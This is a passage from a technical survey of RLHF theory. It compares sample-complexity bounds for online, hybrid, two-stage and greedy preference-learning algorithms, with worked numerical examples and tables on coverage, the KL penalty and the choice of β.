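The method requires neither an offline dataset nor good coverage from the reference model. The number of comparisons needed depends on the dimension of the reward class rather than the size of the language model, which Xiong and colleagues regard as an advantage of training a separate reward model.

The theorem defines the number of rounds T as the smallest positive integer n with n ≥ d log n. Taken literally, this gives T = 1, because log 1 = 0. The proof requires the next integer that satisfies the inequality, which is 648 for d = 100 and about 12,000 for d = 1,280. Even this is slightly too small when ε is tiny. T must also grow like d log(1/ε), because m grows like 1/ε² and appears inside the logarithm.

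Spreading the same number of comparisons over more rounds does not weaken the bound. When T is well above d log d, the bound on the best round's loss is of order d/(γ√(mT)), which depends on m and T only through the total number of comparisons, mT. Xiong and colleagues also analyse batches of one comparison. In that case the total loss of the T main policies is at most of order d√T/γ, so an average loss of ε again takes on the order of d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons. Using fewer rounds can weaken the bound considerably. If d = 100 and the logarithm is 10, going from 1,000 rounds to 100 raises the bound on U in the best round by a factor of about 110. At one round a week, even 648 rounds would take more than 12 years.

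### Finding the good round

Theorem 3 guarantees that a good round exists but doesn't identify it. The algorithm returns whichever main policy does best on validation data, and the theorem doesn't account for the labels this takes. Validation comparisons also measure how often people prefer one policy's responses to another's, which can differ from the ranking by average reward. A policy with the higher average reward can still lose most comparisons if a few much better responses raise its average while its typical response is somewhat worse.

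The proof suggests a way to choose which policy to return without extra labels. Since κU_t bounds the loss in every round, the researcher can return the main policy from the round with the smallest U_t, which the algorithm has already computed to choose π². In the version with one comparison per round, the main policy from a random round is also good on average, because the theorem for that version bounds the sum of the losses.

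### What the online guarantee costs

For the offline algorithm with single-policy coverage, the corresponding sample size was d/(cγ²ε²), where c measures how well the data cover the one direction that matters. The online bound replaces 1/c with d, so it is smaller when coverage is poor (c < 1/d) and larger when coverage is better than that. The extra factor of d comes from applying Cauchy–Schwarz to each pair separately. As the earlier comparison of in-sample errors showed, this overstates the typical error by a factor of √d, and therefore the sample size by a factor of d.

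With d = 100, γ = 0.197 and ε = 0.01, the theorem requires 26 million comparisons in each of 648 rounds, or about 17 billion in total, ignoring constants. With the 1.4 million comparisons that Meta collected during training, d/(γ√n) is 0.43 for d = 100 and 5.5 for d = 1,280. The value of 5.5 is uninformative, because the reference model's loss is at most 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

The rate is 1/ε² because this proof, like the offline one, bounds suboptimality by the estimation error instead of its square. The theorem's bound includes the term −β KL(π*‖π¹), but the proof doesn't use it to get a faster rate. Work such as *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does use the curvature of the KL term, and regret then grows like log T instead of √T.

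### Starting from an offline dataset

In the hybrid setting of Xiong and colleagues, an offline dataset exists and the reference model π₀ supplies the second response in every round. The loss of the main policy π¹ then splits into the error in its estimated advantage over π₀ and the error in the estimated advantage of π* over π₀. Every round compares π¹ with π₀, so the potential lemma bounds the first error. The algorithm doesn't deliberately collect responses typical of π*, so the second error is controlled only if the data happen to cover them.

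Let v be the difference between the average features of π* and π₀. Theorem 2 states that, for the same number of rounds as before, some round t₀ has

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^1_{t_0})\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{\gamma^2m}}+\kappa\,\|v\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where Σ includes the offline comparisons and the online ones up to that round. To turn this into a rate, Xiong and colleagues assume that there is an exponent α between 0 and 1 and a constant C_cov such that

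$$(mT)^{1-\alpha}\,\|v\|_{\Sigma_{\rm off}^{-1}}\le C_{\rm cov},$$

where Σ_off contains only the offline data. The second term is then at most κC_cov(mT)^{α−1}. (In this version of the bound, the theorem as printed has d² instead of d in the first term, but the proof gives d.)

The exponent α reflects the relative sizes of the two datasets. Under the single-policy condition from the offline analysis, ‖v‖ is at most 1/√(c·n_off), where n_off is the number of offline comparisons. If n_off = mT, the bound is (mT)^{−1/2}/√c, so the assumption holds with α = 1/2 and C_cov = 1/√c. For Llama 2, with 1.5 million offline and 1.4 million online comparisons, α is 0.498. If n_off were only √(mT), α would be 3/4, and cutting the second term tenfold would require 10,000 times as many online comparisons and 100 times as many offline ones.

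The assumption therefore requires the offline dataset to grow along with the online one. If the offline dataset stays fixed, the second term of this bound never falls below κ/√(c·n_off), however many online comparisons the researcher collects, because the bound does not account for the online data's coverage of v.

At α = 1/2, the total number of online comparisons is of order

$$\frac{d^2+d\,C_{\rm cov}^2}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}.$$

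With C_cov² = 1/c, the part containing C_cov equals the offline requirement d/(cγ²ε²). (The appendix of Xiong and colleagues gives C_cov² = d/c, which is too large by a factor of d for the same reason as their offline sample size.) The hybrid bound is therefore never smaller than the bound for the offline algorithm alone, so the theorem does not show that online data help.

### Whether online data help when offline data suffice

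Xiong and colleagues argue that collecting online data can help even though the offline algorithm already works under the same assumption. As training proceeds, the main policy π¹ moves towards π*, so comparisons of π¹ with π₀ become more like comparisons of π* with π₀. These comparisons reduce the uncertainty of v, so C_cov should shrink "for many average instances". Xiong and colleagues prove no bound in which C_cov falls, and they rely on their language-model experiments to support the intuition.

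The length and citation example gives some idea of when the argument holds. As before, β is 0.1 and the true weight on citations is 0.5. Only about 100 of the 20,000 offline comparisons are informative, meaning that exactly one response cites a source, so the standard error of the estimated citation weight is about 0.2. In the next round, labellers compare the main policy with the reference model on 20,000 prompts. The table shows the outcome for four possible offline estimates of the citation weight, assuming the length weight is correctly estimated as zero.

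| Estimated weight | Main policy's citation rate | Its penalized loss | Informative pairs in the round | Standard error afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.028 | 185 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 4.8% | 0.017 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 27% | 0 | 5,400 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 73% | 0.046 | 14,600 | 0.02 |

Another 20,000 pairs from the reference model would bring the standard error down to 0.15, so the online round is better in all four cases, but by very different amounts. An overestimate is corrected quickly, because the policy cites sources constantly and the labellers get thousands of chances to disagree. An underestimate makes the policy avoid the responses that would reveal the error, and if the estimate is 0.1, the online round is barely better than more offline data.

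Choosing the most uncertain second policy solves this problem. With the same data, an estimate of 0.1 and κ = 7.2, the KL budget allows a second policy that cites a source in about 98% of its responses. The round yields about 19,500 informative pairs instead of 185. The labellers see many more citations than the final model should produce, but the weight is then known to within about 0.015.

### The second policy in practice

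Finding the second policy is easy in the example because there are only four kinds of response, but it is much harder for a language model. The algorithm has to maximize a norm, which is a convex function, so there can be many local maxima. Evaluating the norm also requires a policy's average features over all possible responses. As with pessimism, there is no formula for the uncertainty if the reward model is a neural network with trained features.

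Xiong and colleagues list several substitutes. For Claude, Anthropic compared responses from models saved at different stages of training. For Llama 2, Meta also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the responses are. A third substitute is best-of-n sampling from the main policy. Its KL divergence from the main policy is at most log n − (n−1)/n, or about 1.2 for n = 8.

All of these substitutes produce pairs that differ, but none selects pairs for their uncertainty. Best-of-n favors whatever the reward model rates highly. In the citation example with an estimate of 0.1, best-of-8 would cite a source in 5% of its responses and give about 1,200 informative pairs, more than 185 but far fewer than 19,500. If the estimate were slightly negative, best-of-8 would make citations even rarer. Theorem 3 doesn't cover any of these substitutes.

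### Optimism as a term in the DPO objective

*Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to explore without estimating uncertainty. It first proves that some form of deliberate exploration is necessary. Online DPO draws both responses from the current policy, refits on all the data and repeats. For any β below about 0.087, there is a problem with just two responses in which, with constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½e^{1/(8β)} rounds has a penalized loss of at least 1/8. That is 6 rounds at β = 0.05 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. If the reference model rarely gives the better response, online DPO may not see it for a very long time.

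Their algorithm, XPO, draws one response a from the current policy and the other, ã, from the reference model. Xie and colleagues point out that drawing both from the current policy can fail at small β even when the reference model has good coverage. After each round, the new policy minimizes the usual DPO loss plus a bonus term:

$$\alpha\sum_{i}\log\pi(\tilde a_i|x_i)\;-\;\sum_{i}\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^w|x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i^w|x_i)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_i^l|x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i^l|x_i)}\Big),$$

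with aʷ and aˡ as before and α now standing for the strength of the bonus.

The bonus, which lowers the probability of responses that the reference model gave, is a form of optimism. Let π be the Gibbs policy of some estimated reward r̂. Then −β log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) equals β log Z_{r̂}(x) − r̂(x,a). Averaged over the reference model's responses, this is the improvement over the reference model that r̂ predicts, meaning the maximum of the estimated penalized objective minus its value at π₀. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, the bonus therefore selects one that predicts a large improvement. The policy is good if that prediction is right. Otherwise, it will give the overrated responses in the next round, and the labels will correct the estimate.

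The guarantee has the form

$$n=\tilde O\!\left(\frac{C_{\rm cvb}\,\log|\Pi|}{\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

leaving out factors for the range of rewards. Here |Π| is the number of policies in the class, and C_cvb, the coverability, is the largest ratio between the probability that an allowed policy gives a response and the probability under the best possible sampling distribution. The coverage measures in the offline analyses use the reference model's own distribution instead. In the two-response problem that defeats online DPO, coverability is at most 2, however rarely the reference model gives the better response. The bound contains no factor of e^{1/β}, so it remains useful when β is very small.

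In other respects, the result is close to that of Xiong and colleagues. The rate is still 1/ε², and the theorem covers only the best round, so one needs validation data to identify it. The sample size contains a factor of e^{4R} for rewards between 0 and R, compared with roughly e^{2B} from 1/γ² in Theorem 3. Xie and colleagues also handle general policy classes and model a response as a sequence of tokens, and a more general version of their theorem gives a polynomial bound for linear problems. The main practical difference is that one can run gradient descent on their objective. However, the theorem assumes that training finds the minimum, and the bonus makes the objective non-convex even for Gibbs policies of linear rewards. Xie and colleagues expect the minimization to become harder as β goes to zero, which is when exploration is most needed.

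### Later analyses of the same loop

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (2025) instead puts the optimism into the main policy. For linear rewards, it bounds the accumulated loss over T rounds by order d√T/γ, and batches of k comparisons multiply this bound by 1/√k. Reaching an average loss of ε then takes d²/(γ²ε²) comparisons, the same as in Theorem 3, so moving the optimism from the second policy to the main one simplifies the algorithm without reducing the number of labels.

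Other work drops exploration entirely. According to *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), the accumulated loss grows only like log T when the algorithm samples from the Gibbs policy of the current estimate, without computing uncertainty. This is consistent with the failure of online DPO at small β. The result relies on the KL penalty to keep every candidate policy within a bounded probability ratio of the reference model, but that ratio can be exponentially large in 1/β. The constant in front of log T must then be large enough to cover all the rounds in which online DPO is stuck.

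Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, counts only whether the response with the highest estimated reward is the best one. If the best response beats all others by a fixed gap on every prompt, the greedy loop's accumulated shortfall stays bounded no matter how many rounds it runs. However, for pairs of responses, rewards between −1 and 1, and β = 0.1, the bound on the number of bad rounds contains a factor of e⁸⁰, or about 5.5 × 10³⁴.

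*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) proves that the loss of a greedy policy is quadratic in the estimation error for any strongly convex penalty, not just the KL divergence, even if preferences are cyclic. Leaving out a factor for how well the features are spread, its fast bound grows like d⁴(log T)²/β and its slow bound like d²√T. With d = 100 and β = 0.1, the fast bound is smaller only after more than 10 billion rounds.

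All the guarantees above keep the original reference model in the penalty. Some iterative variants of DPO use the previous round's policy instead, and Xiong and colleagues note that the estimated reward then eventually dominates. For a fixed reward, the policy after k rounds is proportional to π₀ times e^{kr/β}, so ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as one round at β = 0.1. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) likewise finds that careless choices of the sampling and reference policies can cause oscillation and collapse to a few responses.

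Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) come closest to proving that online data improve coverage, in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. They study online DPO for Gibbs policies of linear rewards, drawing both responses from the current policy. They define coverage C(r) as the largest factor by which the feature covariance of π* can exceed that of a policy whose parameter is within r of the optimum, and show that it is at most e^{2r}. A large enough first batch brings the policy closer to π*, which improves coverage and makes the next batch more informative. They conclude that log(1/ε) rounds are enough, each with a batch of about C(R) comparisons, where R is the initial distance from the optimum. Any method that samples only from the reference model needs on the order of C(R)/ε² comparisons in the worst case.

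In a simplified version of the recursion, without constants or the dimension, a batch of n comparisons from a policy at distance r leaves an error of about √(C(r)/n), which becomes the distance for the next round. With R = 5, C(r) = e^{2r} and n = e¹⁰, or about 22,000, the errors after three rounds are 1, 0.018 and 0.0069. Spending all 66,000 comparisons on the reference model's responses would leave an error of 0.58. Further rounds of the same size would leave the error near 1/√n = 0.0067, because n noisy labels can't determine a parameter more accurately than that. The logarithmic count therefore can't hold for arbitrarily small ε. To reach a smaller ε, the batches must grow like 1/ε², but without the extra factor for poor coverage.

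The first batch still has to be large enough to contain some of the good responses. Kim and colleagues include the factor 1/β in R, so with reward weights of length up to 1 and β = 0.1, the general upper bound e^{2R} on C(R) is about 5 × 10⁸. Structure in the features can make C(R) far smaller. To avoid depending on C(R), they propose mixing in comparisons from a sampling distribution designed in advance to cover every feature direction, and prove that two rounds are then enough.

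## Two rounds of sampling when the reference model covers well

The online algorithms described so far explore on purpose because the reference model may rarely give the best responses. If it covers them well, two rounds of labelling are enough, and neither round requires an estimate of uncertainty. Zhao and colleagues posted this method in November 2024, in the same paper as the squared-error bound, and published it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They call it two-stage mixed-policy sampling:

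1. Draw two responses from the reference model π₀ to each of m prompts, have labellers compare them, and fit a reward r̃ by maximum likelihood.
2. Draw two responses from the Gibbs policy π̃ of r̃ to each of n new prompts, and have labellers compare those.
3. Fit r̂ to all m + n comparisons and return its Gibbs policy π̂.

Both Gibbs policies are defined relative to the original reference model. A team that already trains a reward model and then runs PPO could follow this method by labelling one batch of the tuned model's answers, refitting the reward model and running PPO again from the reference model. Zhao and colleagues consider the main practical advantage to be that nobody has to collect labels while the language model is changing.

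### The theorem and its proof

Let rewards lie between 0 and B, and let D² be the all-policy coverage measure based on features. In the notation used here, Theorem 4.7 sets

$$m=\Theta\!\left(\frac{e^B D^2}{\beta^2}\log\frac{N}{\delta}\right),\qquad n=\Theta\!\left(\frac{e^B}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\log\frac{N}{\delta}\right),$$

and guarantees a penalized loss of order ε with probability at least 1 − 6δ. N is the covering number of the reward class at a fine scale. Theorem 3.8 is the version for observed rewards, with B² in place of e^B.

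The first stage must estimate the reward to within β at every response. After m comparisons of the reference model's responses, the error of r̃ has a within-prompt variance of order e^B log(N/δ)/m under π₀. By the definition of D², the squared error at any response is at most D² times this variance, up to a prompt-dependent shift. With the theorem's value of m, this bound is below β².

The final fit r̂ has to meet the same standard, so it reuses the first-stage comparisons. Maximum likelihood limits the sum of squared errors over all m + n pairs, and therefore over the first m. A fit to the second-stage pairs alone would be accurate on the responses that π̃ often gives, but it could badly overestimate the reward of a response that π̃ almost never gives, as in the earlier example of the rare bad response.

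Up to shifts, r̃ and r̂ are now both within β of r*. Every reward on the straight line from r* to r̂ is then within 2β of r̃, so the weights e^{r/β} that define the Gibbs policies differ by a factor of at most e². The normalizers can differ by another factor of e². So every policy on the path from π* to π̂ gives each response at most e⁴ ≈ 55 times as often as π̃ does.

The variance formula requires the error to be small under the policies on that path, and the second stage sampled from a policy close to all of them. For some policy π_s on the path,

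$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_s}\big[(\Delta-b)^2\big]\le\frac{e^4}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi}\big[(\Delta-b)^2\big]\lesssim\frac{e^4\,e^B\log(N/\delta)}{\beta\,n},$$

where b(x) is the average error under π̃ at prompt x. The last step works because π̃ is fixed before the second stage begins, so the n pairs are independent draws from it. Setting the right side equal to ε gives the theorem's n.

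Reducing the first-stage error from β to β/2 takes four times as many comparisons in that stage, but lowers the factor of 55 in the second stage to e² ≈ 7.4.

### Why coverage becomes a fixed cost

If the reference model supplies every pair, D² log N/(βε) pairs are needed, as in the offline setting, because they must reduce the mean squared error to about βε. In the two-stage method, the reference model's pairs only have to reduce it to β², however small ε is. Pairs from π̃, for which the coverage factor is the constant e⁴, then reduce it to βε. D² is therefore a factor in m but not in n. Zhao and colleagues call this an additive rather than multiplicative dependence on coverage.

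The second round of labels is essential to this. Liu (2026), in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions*, reports that the offline rate is settled for a simpler problem with K actions, observed rewards and data from the reference policy alone. For ε below β, the number of samples must grow like KC/(βε), where C is the largest ratio of an action's probability under π* to its probability under the reference policy. The whole number of samples is therefore multiplied by C.

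The table uses a linear class with d = 50, D² = 50 and β = 0.1. It sets e^B and all constants to 1 and replaces log N with d. The last column is the bound for a single round of pairs from the reference model.

| Target loss ε | First stage m | Second stage n | Total | Reference model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 250,000 | 5,000 | 255,000 | 250,000 |
| 0.01 | 250,000 | 50,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 million |
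| 0.002 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 12.5 million |
| 0.001 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 750,000 | 25 million |
| 0.0001 | 250,000 | 5 million | 5.25 million | 250 million |

At ε = 0.01, the first round uses five sixths of the labels. The two rounds use the same number at ε = β/D² = 0.002, and the second uses more when ε is smaller than that. Adding the second round saves no labels when ε is as large as β, but the saving approaches a factor of D² as ε shrinks.

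With the true constants from the proof for observed rewards, 128 for the first stage and about 43e⁴ ≈ 2,350 for the second, the two stages are equal at ε ≈ 0.037 instead of 0.002. The theorem's fine covering scale also makes log N about 600 instead of 50, but this affects both stages equally.

The table assumes the best possible coverage for 50 features, since D² is at least d. With 1,280 features, as in the embeddings of Ziegler's GPT-2, the first stage takes at least 1,280²/β² comparisons, or 164 million at β = 0.1, and the second takes only 1.3 million at ε = 0.01. The total number of comparisons then hardly depends on ε for any useful target loss. The first stage is this large partly because the proof is conservative. The squared error at a typical response after m comparisons is of order D²/m, and the extra factor of d comes from requiring accuracy at every response simultaneously.

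In the example of length and citations, d = 2 and D² = 400, so for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 the formulas give m = 80,000 and n = 2,000. Suppose the true citation weight is 0.5. Only about 400 of the first 80,000 pairs contain exactly one response that cites a source, so the standard error of the citation weight is about 0.1, equal to β. Without the second stage, the loss would be about 0.011 by the large-sample estimate.

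If the first estimate is within one standard error of the truth, the intermediate policy π̃ cites a source in 12% to 50% of its responses. The 2,000 pairs sampled from π̃ then reduce the loss to between 0.003 and 0.005. Sampling only from the reference model would take roughly 165,000 to 280,000 comparisons to reach the same loss.

### Coverage measured by probability ratios

Zhao and colleagues also prove a version under KL-ball coverage, with C_KL taken over a ball of radius 2B/β. Corollary 4.10 then requires

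$$m\asymp n=\Theta\!\left(\frac{C_{\rm KL}\,e^B}{\beta\,\varepsilon}\log\frac{N}{\delta}\right),$$

and Corollary 3.13 is the counterpart for observed rewards. Coverage multiplies the whole budget again. The proof moves directly from the path policies to the reference model at a cost of C_KL and never uses the pairs from π̃, so the corollary gives no reason to run a second stage. In the citation example C_KL is 800, and the formula gives 1.6 million comparisons per stage, compared with 82,000 in total under the feature-based condition.

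The additive argument fails here because C_KL controls averages over prompts, while the factor e⁴ requires the error to be below β on every prompt. A large error on one prompt in a million barely changes the average, yet on that prompt π̃ and π* can be far apart. Such a prompt also adds little to the penalized loss, so an additive bound may well be possible. Zhao and colleagues leave this question open.

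### The reward range

The factor e^B multiplies both stages, so at B = 5 the table's 300,000 comparisons become 44 million.

The printed proof doesn't quite establish e^B. It lower-bounds the squared difference between two preference probabilities by e^{−B} times the squared difference between the reward gaps, because the logistic function's slope is at least e^{−B}. But the slope must be squared too, which gives e^{−2B}. For example, at B = 5, reward gaps of 5 and 4 give preference probabilities of 0.9933 and 0.9820. The squared difference between these probabilities is 0.00013, well below the claimed lower bound of e^{−5} ≈ 0.0067. The theorem still holds, because an earlier line in the proof compares the square roots of the probabilities, and bounding those directly does give e^{−B} up to a constant.

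In the second stage, e^B is probably too pessimistic, because at small β most pairs from π̃ consist of two responses with similar, high rewards.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) argues that such factors make guarantees vacuous for language models, because for many pairs of responses people almost always prefer the same one, which implies a wide reward range under the Bradley–Terry model. It presents an algorithm without the exponential factor, which Xie and colleagues had conjectured was unavoidable. According to *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the methods in this line measure regret in preferences instead of rewards and add an exploration bonus. The two-stage method doesn't need this bonus.

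### The optimizer

The method assumes an exact optimizer twice, but the first use can be less accurate because the intermediate policy only supplies response pairs. If PPO produces a policy that samples every response with at least half its probability under π̃, the factor of 55 becomes 110 and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The proof fails if PPO collapses onto a few kinds of response, because the second stage then collects no data on the others.

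At the survival rate that Xiong and colleagues calculated for β = 0.1, sampling π̃ exactly by rejection would take more than two billion draws from the reference model to produce the 100,000 responses for 50,000 pairs. The final policy has to be optimized accurately, because more labels cannot make up for error in that step.

### What the coverage condition demands

The coverage condition is the most restrictive assumption, because D² also depends on directions in feature space that don't affect people's preferences. If people in the citation example care only about length, the first stage still takes 80,000 comparisons to estimate a citation weight of zero. The bound for the pessimistic method of Zhao, Ji and colleagues depends on D²_{π*} instead. In this case D²_{π*} is 2, and the same rough calculation gives a bound of 4,000 comparisons. If people care only about citations, D²_{π*} is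 109 and the pessimistic bound is 218,000, so the two-stage method does better. With constants set to 1, the two-stage method needs fewer comparisons when D²_{π*} is larger than 1 + εD²/β, which is 41 here.

For a linear class, a researcher can check much of this before collecting any labels, because D² depends only on the features of the reference model's responses. If those features have length at most 1, D² is at most 4 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix.

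The first stage becomes impractical when the reference model almost never gives the best response. A proof in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) uses a problem in which one unknown response earns reward 1 and all others earn 0. If the reference model gives that response with probability e^{−1/(2β)}, the optimal policy still reaches a penalized objective of at least about ½, so a policy that misses the response is far from optimal. At β = 0.02 this probability is about 10⁻¹¹. A learner that samples from the reference model would need tens of billions of draws to see the response once, and until then it can only guess which response earns the reward. If each response has its own feature, D² in the two-stage theorem is about 7 × 10¹⁰.

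The guarantee in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* needs no coverage condition, but it contains a factor of e^{1/β}, which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1. At that β, the two-stage guarantee is therefore usually better if D² is in the hundreds.

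## When the KL penalty alone supplies the caution

Like pessimism, exploration and good coverage, the KL penalty protects against limited data, because it keeps the trained policy close to responses the reference model gives. This is enough on its own at moderate β, but the guarantees that rely on it become very weak when β is small.

### One lucky comparison

Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four responses and linear rewards. They prove that always giving the response with the highest maximum-likelihood reward leads to an expected shortfall in true reward of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above 1. If the uncertainty is subtracted from the estimated rewards, the shortfall on the same problem shrinks like 1/√n with high probability.

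A smaller example shows why more data may not help. Suppose responses A, B and C have unrelated true rewards of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the fit allows any rewards between 0 and 1. Labellers compare A with B many times, but C with A only once, and there is a 33% chance that they prefer C. If they do, the likelihood increases with the gap between C and A, so the fit raises C to 1 and lowers A to 0.4, the lowest value the other comparisons permit. The greedy policy then always gives C, the worst response. Averaged over both outcomes of the single comparison, the greedy policy's expected shortfall is 0.23, and further comparisons of A with B do not change it.

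The example now adds the KL penalty. Its reference model gives A and B about half the time each and C once in 20,000 responses, so 10,000 pairs contain C about once. The table shows the trained policy after a labeller has preferred C.

| β | e^{1/β} | Share of C in the trained policy | Penalized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.011% | 0.00006 |
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.18% | 0.0019 |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 3.8% | 0.046 |
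| 0.05 | 490 million | 94% | 1.08 |

The estimate of C is equally wrong in every row. The penalty makes the error harmless at β = 0.2 but has little effect at β = 0.05. Zhu and colleagues suggested in 2023 that the penalty used for InstructGPT is a form of pessimism because it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data, but they did not prove a bound for it.

### A bound in both directions

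The first section noted that, for rewards between 0 and 1, a Gibbs policy gives no response more than e^{1/β} times as often as the reference model does. The same reasoning gives a lower limit, because e^{r/β} is at least 1 and the normalizer is at most e^{1/β}:

$$e^{-1/\beta}\le\frac{\pi_r(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\le e^{1/\beta}.$$

The upper limit partly replaces pessimism, because it holds no matter how much the fit overestimates a response. The lower limit partly replaces optimism, because a response that the fit wrongly rates at zero keeps a fraction of its original probability, so an online learner will eventually sample it again and correct the estimate. Without the penalty, neither limit exists, because the best policy is deterministic and the ratio between two deterministic policies can be infinite.

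### Logarithmic regret with optimism

Regret is the sum of the penalized losses of the policies a learner uses in rounds 1 to T. It grows like √T if the loss in round t shrinks like 1/√t, and like log T if the loss shrinks like 1/t. The 1/t rate corresponds to a sample size of order 1/ε for a loss of ε.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* gives the first logarithmic bound that needs no coverage assumption. The learner gives one response per round and observes a noisy numerical reward. It fits a reward by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty (capped at 1), and uses the Gibbs policy of the sum in the next round. With high probability its regret is of order

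$$\frac{1}{\beta}\;d_{\mathcal R}\,\log(NT/\delta),$$

where N is the number of reward functions in the class, or a covering number for infinite classes. The eluder dimension d_R is the largest total of squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, that any sequence of T prompts and responses can produce. For linear rewards, the elliptical potential lemma makes d_R about d log T, and log N is also about d log T, so the bound is of order d²(log T)²/β.

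The proof mirrors the offline argument with pessimism. There, the lowered estimate made Δ ≤ 0, and the mean of Δ² was largest under π*. Here, the bonus makes Δ ≥ 0. The covariance of Δ² and Δ along the path from π* to π̂ is then zero or positive, so the mean of Δ² never decreases and is largest at π̂. The exact variance formula gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\Delta^2].$$

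This is convenient because the learner samples from π̂ next, so a large error under π̂ produces informative data. The eluder dimension limits how often such large errors can occur. According to the paper's proof outline, each response's term is largest at π̂. That can fail for a response with a small error, because its probability falls along the path, but the sum over responses still increases.

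For linear rewards, the older analyses bound the regret at order d√T log T. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds (d log T/β)². For d = 100 and β = 0.1, this threshold is about 400 million rounds, at which point both bounds give an average loss of about β per round. As in the offline setting, the fast rate helps only when the target loss is below β.

The theorem assumes that feedback is a number rather than a comparison. The researchers chose this setting because developers often train reasoning models on a score for correctness. They expect known techniques to extend the result to comparisons, but don't prove it.

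### Dropping the bonus

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* removes the bonus and proves logarithmic regret for comparisons. Its online algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw one response from the current policy and one from the reference model, and ask a labeller which is better.
2. Refit the reward by maximum likelihood to all comparisons so far.
3. Take the Gibbs policy of the new estimate as the next policy.

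This is how XPO collects its pairs too, but XPO also adds an exploration term to its training objective.

The proof has to replace the step that optimism made easy. Let π_s be the policy on the path from π* to the current policy π̂ at which the mean-value bound holds. Because a shift that depends only on the prompt doesn't matter, one can subtract the average of Δ over the reference model's responses, and then

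$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_s,\;a'\sim\pi_0}\big[(\Delta(x,a)-\Delta(x,a'))^2\big].$$

The labellers see pairs from π̂ and π₀, not from π_s and π₀. But π_s gives each response at most e^{1/β} times as often as π₀ does, and π₀ gives it at most e^{1/β} times as often as π̂ does. Replacing π_s with π̂ therefore costs a factor of at most e^{2/β}. What remains is the squared error on the kind of pair that labellers are about to compare, and the eluder dimension bounds its sum as before. The result is

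$$\text{regret}\le\frac{4\,e^{2/\beta+1}}{\beta}\;d_{\mathcal R}\,\log(NT/\delta).$$

The theorem in the main text has e^{1/β}, but the appendix proves the bound with e^{2/β}.

The offline version fits the reward once and returns its Gibbs policy, with no pessimism. It needs

$$n=\frac{6\,e^{2/\beta+1}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{C\log(N/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

comparisons. C measures how well the dataset covers pairs from the reference model, and equals 1 if the reference model produced both responses in every pair. The researchers call this single-policy coverage, but the policy in question is the reference model, whereas in the pessimistic analyses it is π*. The ratio bound takes care of the step from π₀ to π*.

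The same algorithm works when preferences don't come from rewards. In the general preference model, any response can beat any other with any probability, so preferences can run in cycles and there is no reward to maximize. Instead, two policies play a game in which each one's objective is its probability of beating the other, minus a KL penalty for departing from the reference model. This game has a unique equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. That policy is the Gibbs policy in which a response's reward is replaced by its probability of beating a response drawn from the policy itself. A policy's loss is how far its value against its strongest opponent falls below the equilibrium value.

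Greedy sampling again has logarithmic regret and an offline sample size of order 1/ε, compared with √T regret and 1/ε² samples in earlier work on this model. The proof is harder because an error in the estimated preferences also changes which opponent is best. Controlling that change requires several more uses of the ratio bound, and each use increases the exponent in the regret bound's leading constant. That constant is about 16e^{9/β}/β³, which is 130,000 at β = 1 and 2 × 10⁴³ at β = 0.1.

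### What the bound is worth at each β

The factor e^{2/β} is larger than the offline proof requires under the Bradley–Terry model. One response in each pair comes from the reference model, so only the other has to move from π_s to π₀, which introduces a factor of e^{1/β}. The constant needs two corrections, which roughly cancel. The proof divides by the slope of the logistic function where it should divide by the slope squared, and fixing this raises the constant by a factor of three to four. Using the exact variance formula lowers it by a factor of four.

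The table shows the number of comparisons for C = 1 and log(N/δ) = 500, which corresponds roughly to a linear class with 100 features. The last two columns compare the guarantee with keeping the reference model. An earlier section showed that the reference model's loss is at most 1/(8β) and at most 1, so a guarantee above either limit is vacuous.

| β | Loss of 0.01, with e^{2/β} | Loss of 0.01, with e^{1/β} | Better than no training, with e^{2/β} | Better than no training, with e^{1/β} |
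|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 million | 2.2 million | 480,000 | 180,000 |
| 0.2 | 90 billion | 600 million | 1.4 billion | 9.7 million |
| 0.1 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 180 billion | 4 × 10¹³ | 1.8 billion |

With 1.4 million comparisons, the number Meta collected while training Llama 2, the published bound is informative only for β above 0.65, and the sharper bound only for β above 0.33. Ten times as many comparisons would lower the sharper bound's threshold to 0.19. The threshold falls only with the logarithm of the sample size, so collecting more data is a poor way to reach β = 0.1.

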